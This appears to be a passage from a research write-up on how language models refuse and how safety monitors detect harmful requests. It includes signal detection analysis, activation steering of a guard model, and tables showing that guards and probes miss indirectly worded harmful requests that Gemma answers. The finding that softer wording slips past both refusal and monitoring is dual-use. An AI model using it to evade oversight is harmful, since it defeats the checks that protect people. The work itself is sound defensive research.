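Sorting prompts by outcome can produce the table's two apparent categories, one low and flat and the other high, even if the reading is purely graded. Suppose five requests have readings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in their indirect versions, each step in wording adds 1, and the model refuses everything above 2.5.

| Invented wording | Readings | Average if answered | Average if refused |
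|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Direct | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Blunt | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The two groups are 2.5 apart at every level, although neighbouring requests differ by only 1. The average of the answered requests cannot exceed 2.5, however blunt the wording gets, because a request that rises above the threshold moves to the other group.

Pooling the two outcomes avoids this problem. The average harm reading across all 647 requests is then about +2.1 for indirect wording, +3.6 for direct and +4.8 for blunt. The average for these same requests rises by a similar amount at each step, as it would if the reading were graded. But a mixture of low and high readings could produce the same averages, so the distribution within one level matters more.

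Karne's figures for several cuts allow a rough check for two separate categories. About 43 percent of the indirect requests have harm readings between +1.1 and +3.4, which is roughly the range between the averages of answered and refused requests. About 23 percent are between +1.1 and +2.1, and 20 percent are between +2.1 and +3.4. Two clean categories would leave much of this range empty. Noise in the direction could blur two clusters together, but the harm readings show no sign of a gap. The position of the cut isn't evidence of a gap either, because Karne set it to flag 1 percent of ordinary messages.

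The refusal reading looks more like two groups than the harm reading does. Among indirect requests, 94 percent of those refused and 27 percent of those answered exceed the refusal reading's cut of +3.4. For the harm reading, the shares are 66 and 24 percent. These numbers are consistent with a graded harm signal followed by a sharper refusal signal. Some of the overlap may come from the definition of "answered", which includes requests that Gemma refused in seven of eight replies.

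### How much of the harm reading is explicitness

The harm reading falls as the wording softens, even though the request is meant to stay the same. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in a softer version, the reading was 3.8 standard deviations lower in the answered version than in the blunt one. Length can't explain the trend, because the direct versions are the shortest and the indirect ones the longest.

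The lower reading for an indirect request could partly reflect reasonable uncertainty about intent, because the wording gives less evidence of what the person wants. The judges and annotators saw the versions side by side, but Gemma was given only one. Ratings from people who see only the indirect version would help separate uncertainty from a mistake.

The best evidence that explicitness itself matters comes from Qwen3Guard, a guard model. Karne calculated the average shift in its activations from indirect to blunt wording, then added that shift to its activations on other indirect requests without changing their text. A dose of 1 is the full average shift. The table covers indirect requests that Gemma answers and gives the share that the guard flagged.

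| Direction added | Dose 0 | Dose 0.2 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect to blunt, harmful requests | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| The same without its harm component | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| Indirect to blunt, harmless requests | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

In the third row, a direction computed only from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests made the guard flag nearly everything. At a dose of 0.5, it also raised the guard's harm reading by 2.5 standard deviations, about as much as the direction from harmful requests did. The harm reading therefore responds to bluntness itself. The guard's verdict also depends on something other than the harm reading, which hardly changed in the second row.

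The readings represent more than explicitness. Indirect requests that Gemma refuses still have much higher harm readings than those it answers. Karne did not steer Gemma, so the ladder is the only evidence for that model.

The dose ladder varies the danger and keeps the wording fixed, and the wording ladder does the reverse. Readings change along both ladders, although they are different readings in different models. Using one of these readings as a scale of severity would require testing several levels of danger, each worded in several ways, and checking that danger affects the reading more than wording does.

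### Separating discrimination from threshold

A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may just refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

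c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.977) is 2. The first quantity, d', measures how well refusals discriminate between harmful and harmless requests. The second, c, measures where the threshold lies, and a lower c means more refusals.

Suppose a model refuses 97.7 percent of harmful requests and 30.9 percent of harmless ones. The z values are 2.0 and −0.5, so d' is 2.5 and c is −0.75. Under the formulas' assumptions, readings are centred on 0 for harmless requests and 2.5 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model refuses every request with a reading above 0.5, which is 0.75 below the midpoint of 1.25. A second model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of harmless ones. Its d' is almost the same, at 2.6, but its c is 0, so the first model refuses more harmful requests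 only because it is stricter.

The same formula can score Karne's readings if the requests that Gemma refused are treated as the ones to detect. For indirect requests, the harm reading's shares of 66 and 24 percent give a d' of 1.1, and the refusal reading's shares of 94 and 27 percent give 2.2. By this measure, the refusal reading separates the requests Gemma refuses from the others about twice as well as the harm reading does.

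System prompts mostly move the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and the difference went in the same direction in every model. Differences in d' were smaller and less consistent. More detailed instructions also made models more likely to refuse without reliably improving discrimination. The results for the three proprietary models are less certain because each was tested on only 28 to 30 requests.

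Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied the theory to decisions about tools, where they could calculate the strength of the evidence exactly. One question was whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. A score from −3 to 3 measured how much closer to normal the tool would bring the room. In 21 models, the share of yes answers typically jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. No model answered yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. Answers therefore don't necessarily vary by degree when the situation does, although the study measured only the answers, not the readings behind them. Steering moved the models' threshold for acting, much as it moves the threshold for refusing.

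### A blank image moves the threshold

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. None of the requests mentions an image. The researchers tested 17 open models that accept images, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in total.

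The blank image clearly moved the refusal threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. In Qwen3-VL-2B, refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0 to 74.1 percent and refusals of harmful ones from 90.1 to 96.8 percent. Its threshold (c) fell from about −0.5 to −1.25, which means it refused more readily, and its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (d') fell from about 1.5 to 1.2. Across the 22 settings, d' was clearly lower in 8, clearly higher in 3 and not clearly different in 11. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank image, but text of the same length did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings where the researchers could compare them. It is unknown why some models become stricter and others looser.

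These results can also test one simple kind of switch. Suppose the switch turns on for a fixed share q of harmful requests and never for harmless ones. The model refuses whenever the switch is on, and refuses a share F of all other requests at random. The refusal rate for harmful requests is then H = q + (1 − q)F, and a change in strictness alters only F. If the model instead moves a threshold along a continuous reading, d' stays constant. Given the text-only rates and the new F, the two accounts predict different refusal rates for harmful requests. The table compares these predictions for the three largest shifts in each direction.

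| Setting | Harmful requests refused with image | Predicted by moving threshold | Predicted by fixed switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 89% | 92% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93% | 92% | 80% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 29% | 29% | 54% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 70% | 81% | 91% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 71% | 57% | 88% |

The moving threshold predicts refusals more closely in five of the six settings, and in the sixth the predictions barely differ, so a perfect switch with a fixed reach is a poor account of refusal in these models. But signal detection theory assumes two groups of requests with random spread around each centre. That spread could come from differences in severity, or from length and phrasing, so a good fit doesn't show that the reading ranks requests by how bad they are.

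Inside the models, the image seems to affect the decision to refuse more than the judgement of harm. Each token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so an image placed after the request can't change the activations on the request. The harm reading at the end of the instruction is therefore identical with and without the image, yet refusals still changed clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order. At the last token before the reply, the refusal reading rose or fell with refusals in three of five models. It did not in the other two, so the direction used for this reading misses part of what controls refusal.

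In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured the average shift that the image causes at that last token and added it to 100 harmless text-only requests. Refusals rose from 44 to 65. The image itself led to 81 refusals, and a shift of the same size in a random direction led to 39. A monitor that estimates how close a model is to refusing would therefore need to be recalibrated whenever the kind of input changes, because the threshold can move while the harm reading stays the same.

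### When refusal and monitoring share a signal

If a model and its monitor depend on the same reading, anything that lowers that reading weakens both refusal and monitoring. This matters because a monitor is most useful on harmful requests that the model would answer. Karne measured seven monitors on those requests, with each set to flag 1 percent of ordinary messages. The last two columns give the share of indirect requests that each monitor caught.

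| Monitor | Flagged: indirect | Flagged: direct | Flagged: blunt | Caught when Gemma refuses | Caught when Gemma answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe on Gemma | 43% | 79% | 94% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe on Gemma | 45% | 94% | 99% | 71% | 22% |
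| Latent Guard on Gemma | 44% | 72% | 87% | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answers. The first four are separate guard models that read only the text, so the weakness doesn't depend on reading Gemma's activations. The three that read Gemma's activations had a wider gap than every guard except Llama Guard 3. Pooled over the four guards, the gap appeared in all eight harm categories, so differences between kinds of harm don't explain it.

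The linear probe did well on a standard measure, with an AUROC of 0.91 for telling indirect harmful requests from ordinary messages, but it caught only 21 percent of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Combining monitors hardly helped, because they tended to miss the same requests. When a pair flagged a request if either monitor did, no pair beat the best single monitor at the same rate of false alarms. Lowering the threshold on Gemma's harm reading until it flagged 10 percent of ordinary messages still missed half of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

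Retraining worked better. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. The table gives the share of answered indirect requests it caught, its false alarms on two kinds of harmless prompt, and the average share of harmful prompts it caught on 24 other benchmarks.

| Added training data | Answered requests caught | False alarms: indirect wording | False alarms: alarming words | Other benchmarks |
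|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests, all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus safe prompts that resemble harmful ones | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Harmless ladders that include alarming words, plus a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

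Training on harmful ladders alone led the guard to raise false alarms over indirect wording. Adding harmless ladders removed most of those false alarms but also lowered recall somewhat. The guard still flagged 9.4 percent of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process.

Adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones barely reduced these false alarms and eliminated the gains on other benchmarks. The added prompts are all safe and mostly indirect, so the guard probably learned to treat indirect wording as safe. For the last row, training used harmless requests containing alarming words, in all three wordings, and penalised the guard for changing its original verdicts on harmless text. This halved the false alarms on alarming words, but the guard also caught fewer persuasively worded harmful prompts, 23 percent instead of 36.

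Retraining also changed the guard's internal reading. With ladders on both sides, the difference in harm reading between refused and answered indirect requests shrank from 0.72 to 0.12 standard deviations, and 95 percent of the answered ones now exceeded the cut. This helps catch harmful requests, but because the training labels were only "safe" and "unsafe", the training could, as with HARC, flatten real differences in severity along with the differences in wording. Testing this would require a ladder of increasingly dangerous requests.
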